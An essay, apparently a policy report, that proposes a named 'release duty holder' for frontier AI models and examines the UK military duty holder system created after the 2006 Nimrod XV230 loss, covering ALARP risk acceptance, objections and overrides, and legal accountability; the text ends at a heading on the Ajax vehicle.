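# Named sign-off and the right to refuse in decisions to release frontier AI models

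## What it means for a named person to accept or refuse a risk

In several hazardous industries, an activity may go ahead only after a named person has accepted its risk. British military aviation has worked this way since the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft, and comparable posts exist in spaceflight, medicines manufacture and banking. The military calls this person a duty holder, who is personally answerable for keeping the activity's risk acceptable and must stop the activity if the risk becomes unacceptable. Duty holders and their counterparts usually accept a risk through a sign-off, a recorded approval of a step before anyone takes it.

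AI companies face a similar decision whenever they release a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The equivalent post would be a release duty holder, a named person who must accept the risk before the company can deploy the model. The post is hypothetical, though some companies already have parts of it.

### The decisions behind a release

A model begins with training, the long and expensive computation that turns data into a working system. Staff then test what it can do, looking above all for capabilities that could cause mass harm, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on computer networks. If the results are worrying, engineers add safeguards by training the model to decline certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who may use it. The company uses the model internally and may later offer it to customers.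 Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities they test for, which safeguards those capabilities require and who decides.

Amazon's framework, as extracted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), identifies by post the people who receive a warning about a model, but not the people who approve its deployment. Staff test the model's capabilities and safeguards before deployment. If a capability exceeds a set threshold, the testers report to the senior vice-president for the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and reviews the tests of them as part of a go/no-go decision.

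The sequence is also less orderly than it sounds, because safeguards change what is being tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that established practice calls for a fresh assessment after safeguards are added. If the risk is still too high, the developer should add more safeguards, withhold the model, or recall it if it has already been released.

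Outsiders see less of internal use than of any other step, and it often comes before much of the testing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes companies running their best models in-house for weeks or months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 24 February 2026. When it announced the model on 7 April, it gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

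The version of a model used inside a company can be more dangerous than the one released to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, in their own research. An internal research system may also be able to run code on company servers, which a public chatbot cannot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governance of such internal use appeared to be absent. That has begun to change. Before deploying Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic staff carried out an alignment assessment, a check for unintended and harmful behaviour, which is included in the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies it). California's SB 53, as Delaney and colleagues explain, now requires a review of safeguards as part of a decision to deploy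 a model or to "use it extensively internally". If a duty holder's signature covered only public release, the company would already have been running the risk for months before anyone signed.

A decision to release a model usually includes deciding which safeguards it will have and who can use it. Anthropic, for example, released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Whoever signs for a model therefore has to sign for a particular set of safeguards and a particular set of users, and a change to either makes it a different decision.

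### The problem of many hands

By the time an executive approves a release, other people have settled much of what determines its safety. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions include which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

Suppose a released model helps someone carry out a serious attack. The testers had run every test on their list. A manager had judged one odd result unimportant, an engineer had loosened a filter that was blocking harmless questions, and the executive had relied on a two-page summary of all this. Each of them contributed, but it would be hard to fairly hold any one of them responsible for the outcome.

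The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson did not conclude that nobody is responsible. He argued that the two usual responses, blaming the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort what responsibility means.

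Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and if they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Negligent ignorance is no excuse. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake can still be responsible if they should have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because it would equally excuse everyone else involved, leaving nobody responsible. He advises describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but it is much easier to find who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

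Thompson concedes that the harm in a large disaster can exceed the sum of everything that individuals did wrong. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he proposes appointing people in advance to monitor the organisation's structure and correct its defects or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, it is clear that they are to blame, whoever directly caused the failure. They need both independence and inside knowledge, but Thompson admits that these conflict, since people learn most about an organisation by working in it and making friends there.

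His overseers look after structures and do not sign off individual decisions, so the argument supports a release duty holder only by extension. The extension seems reasonable only if the signer also has a duty to find out how the earlier decisions went, because otherwise the signature just adds one more person to those already involved.

### Advising, approving, refusing and stopping

Descriptions of who "oversees" a release tend to blur several different powers.

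An adviser can examine a model and say what is wrong with it. The heads of frontier AI companies recently committed to hosting "embedded" assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this allows deeper and more flexible scrutiny than testing a model from outside, and it probably does. But however good the access, the company can still carry on despite an adviser's objection.

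An approver's consent is part of the procedure, but how much it matters depends on what happens if the approver refuses. A committee member who refuses can be outvoted, and a lone approver's refusal may only send the decision to somebody else who will approve it.

The right to refuse is stronger, because a person who holds it can withhold sign-off, and the step then cannot proceed on that person's authority, either lawfully or under the organisation's procedures. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to the poll before a rocket launch, in which the launch team asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket without anybody having to win an argument. A more senior person may still be able to override the refusal and proceed. The refusal still has value, provided that the senior person has to override it openly and take responsibility for the result.

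The power to stop something already running is separate, and a person can hold it without any say over the launch. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. In AI, it could mean halting a training run, shutting down software agents or cutting off customers. In a recent case, the push to cut off customers came from outside the company. According to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to those two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026, after a US government export-control directive. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall them, so the only control is to refuse before release.

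Holding a power is also different from answering for how one used it. People confuse two senses of answering for a decision: having to explain it, and bearing consequences for it, such as an order to put things right, a lost post or a legal penalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a signed record secures only the explanation, and that "if the record can change nothing, the name is decoration". (Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the subject.) Thompson noticed the same gap in politics, where a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, and the search for the people at fault often ends there.

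### What the person accepts

Risk acceptance is a decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to go ahead with the risk that remains after safeguards. This residual risk is hardly ever zero. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), acknowledges in *ALARP "at a glance"* that harm will sometimes occur even where an employer has controlled a risk as well as the law expects.

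British law expects risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The standard goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the Health and Safety Executive's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

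The UK Ministry of Defence works through a less obvious case in its training slides, *Journey to ALARP* (2019). A piece of equipment with 20 years of service left has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill two people. The ministry values preventing a death at £2 million.

- Benefit of preventing the accident, per year: 0.001 × 2 × £2 million = £4,000
- Over 20 years: £4,000 × 20 = £80,000

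Suppose a modification would remove the risk entirely but cost £300,000, far more than the £80,000 benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. Under ALARP, the £80,000 is multiplied by a "disproportion factor", which in the slides runs from 1 for the lowest class of risk to 10 for the highest. A factor of 6 gives a ceiling of £480,000, so the duty holder has to pay for the modification, while a factor of 2 gives a ceiling of £160,000, so the duty holder may decline. The decision therefore depends on the factor, and according to the slides, choosing it is not always simple. Extending the equipment's life can also change the answer. At 30 years, the ceiling with a factor of 6 rises to £720,000, and a measure that someone properly rejected may start to look like one they should have adopted.

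ALARP alone would permit a terrible risk if reducing it cost too much, so there is a separate test of whether the risk is low enough to be tolerable. HSE insists in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". People put up with a tolerable risk in return for some benefit, and on the understanding that someone is controlling it properly. As a rough upper limit, HSE suggests a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, though it adds that these limits are rarely the deciding factor, because public concern usually constrains the risk first. In the ministry's example, if the same two people faced the hazard all year round, each would run a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which is the limit for workers. The duty holder could then show that every affordable fix was in place and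 still have to ask whether to use the equipment at all.

Little of this arithmetic currently applies to frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly decide by capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but don't measure how likely anyone is to come to harm. Some dangers, such as humans losing control of an AI system, have no relevant accident record from which to estimate their likelihood. Developers also tend to judge each danger separately and seldom explain how they combine these judgements into a decision about the whole model. They set the thresholds themselves, whereas in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A release duty holder would therefore have far less to guide their judgement than an engineer deciding about a modification to a vehicle.

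A person deciding whether to accept a risk might rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases for particular risks. Critics doubt that they suit AI. Engineers developed them for mature systems whose ways of failing they largely understood, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that an argument that cannot rule out unknown dangers may create a false sense of safety. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the argument, and this warning seems a good reason for the person who accepts the risk to ask what the safety case leaves out.

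### Why name anyone

A person who knows in advance that a decision will carry their name has a reason to read the evidence carefully and to ask about awkward results, even those deep in a long report. Thompson argues that incentives work only when they attach to things that people could reasonably believe they are responsible for. A vague share in a committee's decision therefore gives each member only a weak incentive to examine the evidence this carefully.

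Knowing who decided what is also useful afterwards, even if nobody is punished. Thompson's cautionary example is the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. The commission wrote that "information was not shared", and people trying to repair the system could not tell from that sentence which office had failed to share it.

An organisation that appoints someone to answer for a risk may scapegoat that person when the real causes of harm are a budget or deadline they never controlled. Thompson thinks that sanctioning people who could not have prevented the harm is unfair and also weakens incentives.

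The other worry is excessive caution. When people have too much at stake personally, they choose whatever is easiest to defend, which Rosenbacke and colleagues compare to a surgeon refusing the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. They would have reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, by checking whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They accept that this would only reduce the problem. This approach may also encourage a duty holder to approve nearly everything while keeping flawless records.

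## The UK military duty holder after the Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 service personnel aboard. It was the British forces' largest loss of life in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982. The cause was a hazard the aircraft had carried for decades, not enemy fire. Three organisations had recently worked on a safety case that should have identified the hazard. The inquiry into how they missed it led to the creation of the aviation duty holder role.

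### The loss of XV230

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, described the loss of Nimrod XV230 in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). Just after the aircraft finished refuelling in mid-air, two alarms went off almost together, one for fire in the bomb bay and one for smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure, and within two a camera operator reported flames behind the starboard engines. The crew sent a Mayday and turned for Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The crew had followed their training but could not have saved themselves, because the fire had started in a part of the fuselage that nobody could reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

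Although most of the wreckage had disappeared, an RAF board of inquiry concluded that the probable cause was fuel escaping into a bay where it met a duct carrying very hot air. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review, which traced the danger to three design changes. The manufacturer fitted the hot duct in about 1969. A successor company extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made in-flight refuelling permanent in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. He also said that a hot-air duct bursting on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

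### Who signed the safety case

The ministry introduced rules requiring safety cases for its aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod safety case was prepared between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team inside the ministry did the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In the summary reproduced by Parallel Project Training, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that proper care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

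BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004 with 40% of the hazards still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fire hazard around the hot duct, numbered H73, was in both. BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the company's reports. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project, signed it off without reading the reports carefully. The team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable", a classification Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong.

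The handover of the Nimrod safety case took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, knew the safety case existed, though the crews and engineers there knew the aircraft best. BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly and apologised, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

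The Nimrod programme already had sign-offs and an independent adviser, but they failed because each party treated somebody else's work as the real check. Haddon-Cave also found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. He wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would not start from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted the services to keep them short and write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers.

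### Budget cuts and blurred responsibility

Haddon-Cave criticised the people who had signed, but he also argued that years of cuts and reorganisation had weakened the ministry's attention to airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly safely. His chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* dates the decline from the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, a government reappraisal of the armed forces. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported aircraft in service, had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. A former senior RAF officer told the inquiry that people once had to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budget.

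The reorganisations also removed people who might have noticed the problem. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, let full airworthiness audits lapse and removed a senior tier from the chain through which it delegated airworthiness authority. The leader of the Nimrod project team said he felt "abandoned" when that tier disappeared. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not think they excused them.

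By then, Haddon-Cave said in a 2013 speech, it was difficult to work out who was responsible or accountable for what, and the ministry had a huge number of safety committees and working parties. By his account, responsibility before the crash was so scattered that nobody clearly had the job of looking at all the Nimrod's hazards together and grounding the fleet if necessary. After two years, his review singled out ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two successive heads of the logistics organisation.

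### The recommendations and their critics

The review appeared on 28 October 2009 with 84 recommendations. Bob Ainsworth, the Defence Secretary, apologised that day for the mistakes that had led to the deaths and, in a statement carried by Wired-GOV, acknowledged that the ministry had failed in its duty. In December he returned to Parliament with a plan that covered a new military aviation authority, changes to how the ministry managed airworthiness, and its relationship with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The government had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). Haddon-Cave particularly welcomed "an entirely new Duty Holder structure".

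The Military Aviation Authority opened on 1 April 2010 as an independent regulator within the ministry. It writes the safety rules for military flying and audits the people who have to follow them. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* compares each recommendation with the government's reply and shows that some of the acceptances were only partial. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the risk case for every type of aircraft, but the government left the cases with the services and gave the regulator only the job of checking and auditing them. He also wanted the regulator to have a ring-fenced budget. The government agreed "in principle" but left the regulator to seek money through the ministry's ordinary planning process. The government adopted his proposal for three levels of duty holder, but kept the option of adding a commander-in-chief to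 the chain.

Some critics think the ministry's new rules and posts would change little, because it had sound safety rules long before 2009 and people did not follow them. They also object that deciding which rank of duty holder should hold a risk does not reduce it. The review partly supports the first objection, since QinetiQ's sign-off broke existing regulations and the project team ignored its own safety plan. But good rules also need people to enforce them, and Haddon-Cave found that the organisation of airworthiness had become confused and that the ministry had dismantled some of the posts and audits that had once kept people to the rules.

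Critics also dispute when the decline began. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* accuses Haddon-Cave of disregarding evidence that the ministry had a policy of running down airworthiness before 1998. It says he contradicted numerous audits, the RAF's Inspector of Flight Safety and the Chief of Defence Procurement without telling readers. The piece is openly hostile, but some evidence in the Nimrod Review's chapter on the cuts supports its claim that the decline began before 1998. In 1997 senior RAF officers ordered an independent look at the Nimrod fleet. The team reported in July 1998 that it had found too few staff, declining experience and low morale, and that these findings matched those of flight-safety visits over the previous two years. Officials dismissed the report at the time as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave treats it as a warning that the ministry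 failed to heed, but it also described shortages that inspectors had been finding before the Strategic Defence Review, which therefore could not have caused them.

### Three tiers of duty holder

The Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1020* (2014) defines the duty holder role that came out of the Nimrod inquiry. According to its update history, Issue 13, from 29 November 2024, was still the latest version in May 2026. The article's central rule is that duty holders "shall actively manage" air safety, using a safety case for each type of aircraft, so that the risk to life is both as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and tolerable. Most of the rest describes accepted ways of meeting that rule or offers guidance on it.

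| Tier | Who holds the post | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Senior duty holder | The chief of each service, automatically | A properly resourced safety management system, and people with suitable training, experience and equipment |
| Operating duty holder | A two-star officer (an air vice-marshal, for example) whom the service chief appoints by name | Safe operation and maintenance of the aircraft in their area, and the safety case for each type |
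| Delivery duty holder | Usually the commander of an air station, whom the service chief also appoints by name | Safe operation and maintenance of the aircraft in their own, smaller area |

When the service chief nominates a duty holder for either of the lower two tiers, the service must send the regulator evidence that the nominee is suitably qualified, including experience of supervising flying. The regulator then decides whether to endorse the appointment. The nominee should take a course in air safety before starting, and must formally accept the responsibilities. Whenever responsibility for a safety case passes from one person to another, the service must review the whole case, including the training, staffing and equipment on which it depends. In principle, this makes it harder for a new duty holder to take over a safety case that nobody has read.

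Duty holders also appoint advisers, including a senior operator, who checks flying standards, and a chief air engineer. Under the article, operating duty holders should have "all the levers necessary" to manage the risk to life. It is less clear how far they have them, and the authority has changed its position on what duty holders should therefore be responsible for. The Military Aviation Authority's *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015) shifted the emphasis towards "safe operation", on the grounds that duty holders had no authority over the standards of airworthiness and maintenance work. Two years later the authority revised the article again to spell out duty holders' responsibility for continuing airworthiness, which means keeping individual aircraft fit to fly.

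Issue 13 keeps duty holders accountable for operation and maintenance, but when an approved outside organisation does the maintenance, they mainly oversee that work. A separate official, the type airworthiness authority, is accountable for the soundness of the design. Today that official would be largely responsible for the Nimrod's hot duct. But the operating duty holder would still own the safety case that covered the duct, and would have to decide whether the aircraft could fly.

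The duty holders form their own chain alongside the ordinary chain of command. A commander can still order an officer to produce a certain number of aircraft for an exercise, but may not direct or try to influence the safety decisions that officer makes as a duty holder. The officer answers for those decisions to the Defence Secretary, through the more senior duty holders. The Military Aviation Authority hopes for "beneficial tension" between safety and delivery.

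That separation is between roles more than between people. The service chief heads both chains, and an air station commander is usually a duty holder as well. A duty holder who grounds aircraft may still depend for promotion on the people who wanted them to fly, and no rule against influence can entirely remove that pressure.

If a duty holder identifies a risk to life that is not "demonstrably" as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and tolerable, they should stop routine flying. Continued flying requires evidence that the risk meets this standard, so the duty holder can stop without proving that an accident is likely. It is hard to see how anyone who had read the Nimrod safety case, which left 40% of its hazards open, could have shown that the standard was met.

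Reasonable people can still disagree about when to ground a fleet. The coroner at the inquest into the XV230 deaths recommended grounding the Nimrods until engineers had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected the recommendation because he thought the coroner had misunderstood what "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) means.

### What happens when a duty holder refuses

Suppose an operating duty holder is responsible for a fleet of transport helicopters whose gearboxes are wearing out faster than expected. The ministry's support organisation, which supplies the replacements, proposes delaying them for two years to save money. The duty holder thinks the delay would make the helicopters unsafe.

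The duty holder should challenge the proposal and, if it comes before a programme board, submit a formal objection in person or in writing for the minutes. The objection should also go into the records of the ministry's annual budget process and into the helicopters' safety case. For as long as the duty holder maintains the objection, officials should highlight it at each later stage of planning and draw it to the regulator's attention. This is meant to prevent a familiar failure, in which somebody raises a concern once and the people who make the final decision never hear of it.

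The ministry can still delay the gearboxes. If it overrules the objection in the budget process, a named and authorised individual should take responsibility for the decision and have it formally recorded. That person must be at least a two-star officer (NATO rank OF7) or hold an equivalent post. An operating duty holder is also a two-star officer, so the person who overrules the objection may have the same rank as the duty holder.

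The override settles what the ministry will spend on the gearboxes, but not whether the helicopters are safe to fly. Under the article, it "cannot oblige" a duty holder to accept the resulting risk. The duty holder might reduce the risk in another way, perhaps by inspecting the gearboxes more often or restricting the loads. If that is not enough, routine flying should stop, even though this leaves the ministry with helicopters it cannot use.

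A refusal of funds does not make a risk ALARP, either. The test of gross disproportion does not depend on whether this year's budget can cover a safety measure. If new gearboxes would pass the test, the duty holder cannot honestly call the risk ALARP without them or an equally effective alternative. The objection therefore carries weight with the official who declines to pay, who knows that the duty holder may have to ground the fleet and that the file will contain both their names.

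The procedure has gaps. The regulator hears about the objection, but the article does not let it decide the budget. The article also does not restrict a service chief's power to replace a duty holder who keeps refusing, although the regulator would have to endorse the successor and the service would have to review the safety case. Finally, the procedure applies only if the duty holder objects, so it does not catch a doubtful risk that the duty holder accepts without complaint.

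The consultation draft of Issue 13 of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* (2024) marks the passages on objections and overrides as amended. Officials rated the impact of the whole revision as "Minimal", so they evidently did not think it gave duty holders a new veto.

### The operational commander's exception

A duty holder's refusal can stop routine flying, but it cannot always stop a military operation. When the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, assigns aircraft to an operation, an operational commander decides how to use them. The duty holder still answers for the ordinary risks of flying, though not for the risk of enemy attack, as long as the aircraft stay inside their "operating envelope", the limits within which the duty holder has judged flying to be safe. The envelope covers such things as the aircraft's approved roles, technical clearances, tactics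 and crew training.

Responsibility moves to the commander when the commander orders something outside those limits. Suppose a commander wants helicopters to carry more weight than their clearance allows, to evacuate wounded soldiers. If there is time, the commander should ask the duty holder how great the risk is, how to reduce it and whether there is another way to do the job. If the duty holder decides that the heavier load is acceptable, the limits expand to include it and the duty holder is responsible for the risk.

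If the duty holder does not agree, the commander may still go ahead but must personally accept the risk, justify the decision and record it. A duty holder who seriously disagrees can take the matter to the commander of the national contingent or to the Chief of Joint Operations, and any of the three can refer it to the Chief of the Defence Staff. The commander may also depart from the regulator's rules if there is no other way to achieve the aim and the benefit justifies the risk. The commander and the duty holder must then consult the regulator as soon as practicable.

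When an emergency leaves no time for these steps, the commander can act first and justify the decision to the duty holder afterwards. The Military Aviation Authority gives 72 hours as the longest reasonable period for flying outside the limits, "save in the most exceptional of circumstances". After that, the duty holder should widen the limits or the activity should stop.

The exception is justified because wounded soldiers might die if a helicopter that could reach them is grounded, whereas grounding one on an exercise means only some lost training. It is also dangerous, because the commanders who judge how necessary it is to break the limits are under pressure to complete the mission. The time limit and the written record are there to stop an emergency measure from becoming routine.

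The exception would probably not have covered XV230, even though the aircraft was flying over a war zone. It was on a routine mission, refuelling with equipment that had been permanently fitted for years. The danger arose within the aircraft's normal limits, so under today's rules the duty holder would have been responsible for the risk.

### What "personally legally accountable" means

The authority describes duty holders as "personally legally responsible and accountable". It says they have a "personal legal duty of care" towards the people under their command, anyone temporarily involved in their flying, and members of the public whom the flying might affect. The law behind these phrases is more ordinary than the special liability they seem to describe.

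According to the MAA External Audit Panel, the regulator's status and authority come from a charter that the Defence Secretary signed in August 2010. Because the article is not an Act of Parliament, breaking it is not in itself a crime under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the main British statute on workplace safety. A prosecutor could still use the article as evidence of what a careful duty holder should have done.

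The 1974 Act places its broadest duties on employers, who must protect their workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 48 applies those duties to the Crown, which includes the Ministry of Defence, but exempts the Crown from prosecution under the Act. If the ministry breaches its duties, the Health and Safety Executive can only issue a Crown censure, which carries no fine and formally records that there would have been enough evidence to prosecute if the ministry had not been immune.

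Individuals do not share that immunity. Section 48 applies the Act's criminal offences to people in the service of the Crown and treats them as employees. Under section 7, employees must take reasonable care at work for the safety of anyone whom their acts or omissions may affect. Prosecutors could therefore charge a duty holder who carelessly allowed unsafe flying, but could not charge the ministry under the same Act for underfunding the fleet. They would have to prove that the duty holder had personally failed to take reasonable care, not just that he or she held the post when an aircraft crashed. The Act also applies mainly within Great Britain, so after a crash abroad prosecutors would first have to consider whether the duty holder's failure had taken place in Britain.

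An officer whose gross negligence caused a death could also be charged with manslaughter, and the Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence for service personnel to perform a duty negligently. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 allows prosecutors to charge the ministry itself over some deaths, but its exemptions cover combat operations, direct preparation for them and some hazardous training. Bereaved families seeking compensation would normally sue the ministry rather than the individual officer, because the ministry is liable for its employees' negligence.

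Most of these duties apply to any commander. The Military Aviation Authority acknowledges in its guidance that the duty holder system does not relieve other commanders of their own duty of care under the common law and the 1974 Act. The appointment mainly affects what could be proved in court. It establishes in advance who was supposed to know about a risk, and the duty holder's training and advisers make ignorance a poor excuse. A duty holder who objected and lost the argument would have good evidence of reasonable care if they then stopped flying, but if they carried on with routine flying, the record of their objection would be written proof that they knew of the danger.

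## How the military system has performed since, and the Ajax vehicle

The most useful evidence about duty holders would be a record of every risk they refused to accept, how their superiors responded and what happened afterwards. Most of that material is in internal safety cases and budget papers, so outsiders have to rely on accident figures, audits and the occasional public failure.

### Accident figures and audits

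Fatal accidents in military flying are so rare that luck has a large effect on the totals. Suppose an air force averages five a decade. If the accidents are independent and its safety never changes, it will still have two or fewer in about one decade out of eight, and a minister could easily mistake such a decade for proof that a reform had worked.

The Nimrod inquiry also led to a new regulator and new arrangements for safety cases at about the same time as duty holders were introduced, so any of these changes might explain a real improvement. In 2010 the RAF retired the Nimrod MR2, the type lost in 2006, and in 2014 British combat operations in Afghanistan ended. Both events changed which aircraft flew and how dangerous the flying was. Near-miss reports are an even worse guide, because a good safety system encourages people to report more near misses.

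Audits mostly check whether a safety system is in place, rather than whether people would use it to stop work. The external panel's audit of the Military Aviation Authority shows how much of Haddon-Cave's system the ministry agreed to build. Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Defence Safety Management System (SMS)* (2026), each part of defence also assesses itself every year on a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "substantial" assurance. A good grade may mean that duty holders have letters of appointment and a procedure for stopping work, but it is little evidence that a colonel would use the procedure with a general waiting for the vehicles.

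Successful refusals also attract little attention, because nobody holds an inquiry if a station commander grounds four helicopters and nothing happens. Ajax, an Army vehicle programme, is well documented because it went wrong, so it can show how sign-off fails in the ministry but not how often it does.

### Duty holding on land and at sea

Duty holding has spread from aviation to the rest of defence, but does not cover everything the forces do. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026), a chapter of the general defence safety policy, requires it wherever regulations do, as for military flying. Otherwise, the head of the relevant "Defence Area" decides. The ministry has four of these areas: the armed forces, the central department, the group that buys equipment and the nuclear organisation. The head must apply duty holding if they consider that the activity is justified, that it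 carries a credible and foreseeable risk to life, and that ordinary safety arrangements are not enough.

In practice, the senior duty holder, typically the head of the Army, Navy or RAF, normally decides whether an activity needs duty holders and notifies the leader above. A service chief who decides that it does becomes personally responsible for ensuring that there are enough resources to do it safely, an extra responsibility the chief avoids by deciding that ordinary arrangements are enough. Each Area must keep a list of the activities to which it has chosen to apply duty holding, but not of those it considered and left out.

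The policy also defines "risk to life" narrowly, as an activity with a high probability of killing someone. Deafness from noise and nerve damage from vibration do not fit that definition. The ministry knows that such injuries can take a long time to appear and tells its Areas to monitor people's health, but it treats this monitoring as part of every employer's ordinary duty of care. An armoured vehicle can kill people in other ways, but a leader thinking only about its noise could conclude that the duty holder rules did not apply.

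The ministry reissued the policy on 1 September 2026 to fit "Defence Reform", its recent reorganisation. The revised policy has four tiers of duty holder, one more than the aviation rules. The heads of the four Areas are now "executive duty holders", which places the Chief of the Defence Staff above the service chiefs in the safety chain as well as the military one. Each duty holder must receive a letter of appointment and formally accept it. Operating and delivery duty holders must be able to show that they can manage the risk, including by moving money within their own area. But if the organisation makes it impossible to align responsibility with budgets, the senior duty holder need only ensure that they have "the necessary influence". They should take the duty holders' course within three months of appointment, or six if it is full, whereas aviation nominees should take it before they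 start.

A senior duty holder who thinks a risk cannot be made both ALARP and tolerable has the authority, and the legal responsibility, to stop the activity. If the risk still cannot be brought within those limits, it goes to the Defence Secretary, and a service chief can take it there directly when time is short. In the meantime the activity "should stop" unless a minister has already endorsed an overwhelming operational need. The policy defines "should" as good practice, not a compulsory requirement, so this rule may not be stricter than the aviation exception, which lets a commander act first in an emergency and justify it later.

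The revised guidance on risk also blurs the two tests a duty holder has to apply. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) treats tolerability as a further decision after a risk is ALARP, but adds that "under most circumstances" a risk counts as tolerable when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate, which is the ALARP test again. A duty holder who relied on the second passage might never ask whether the activity was worth doing.

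Land duty holders do have some practical effect. In December 2025 about 6,000 Army support trucks were off the road with broken parts. Luke Pollard, the Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry, told MPs that duty holders could still allow the trucks to run within strict limits during repairs, according to Hansard's *Ajax Armoured Vehicle* (2025). Pollard had come to the House that day to explain Ajax, where the system had not worked properly, and he offered the trucks as an example of it working as it should.

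### The first Ajax injuries

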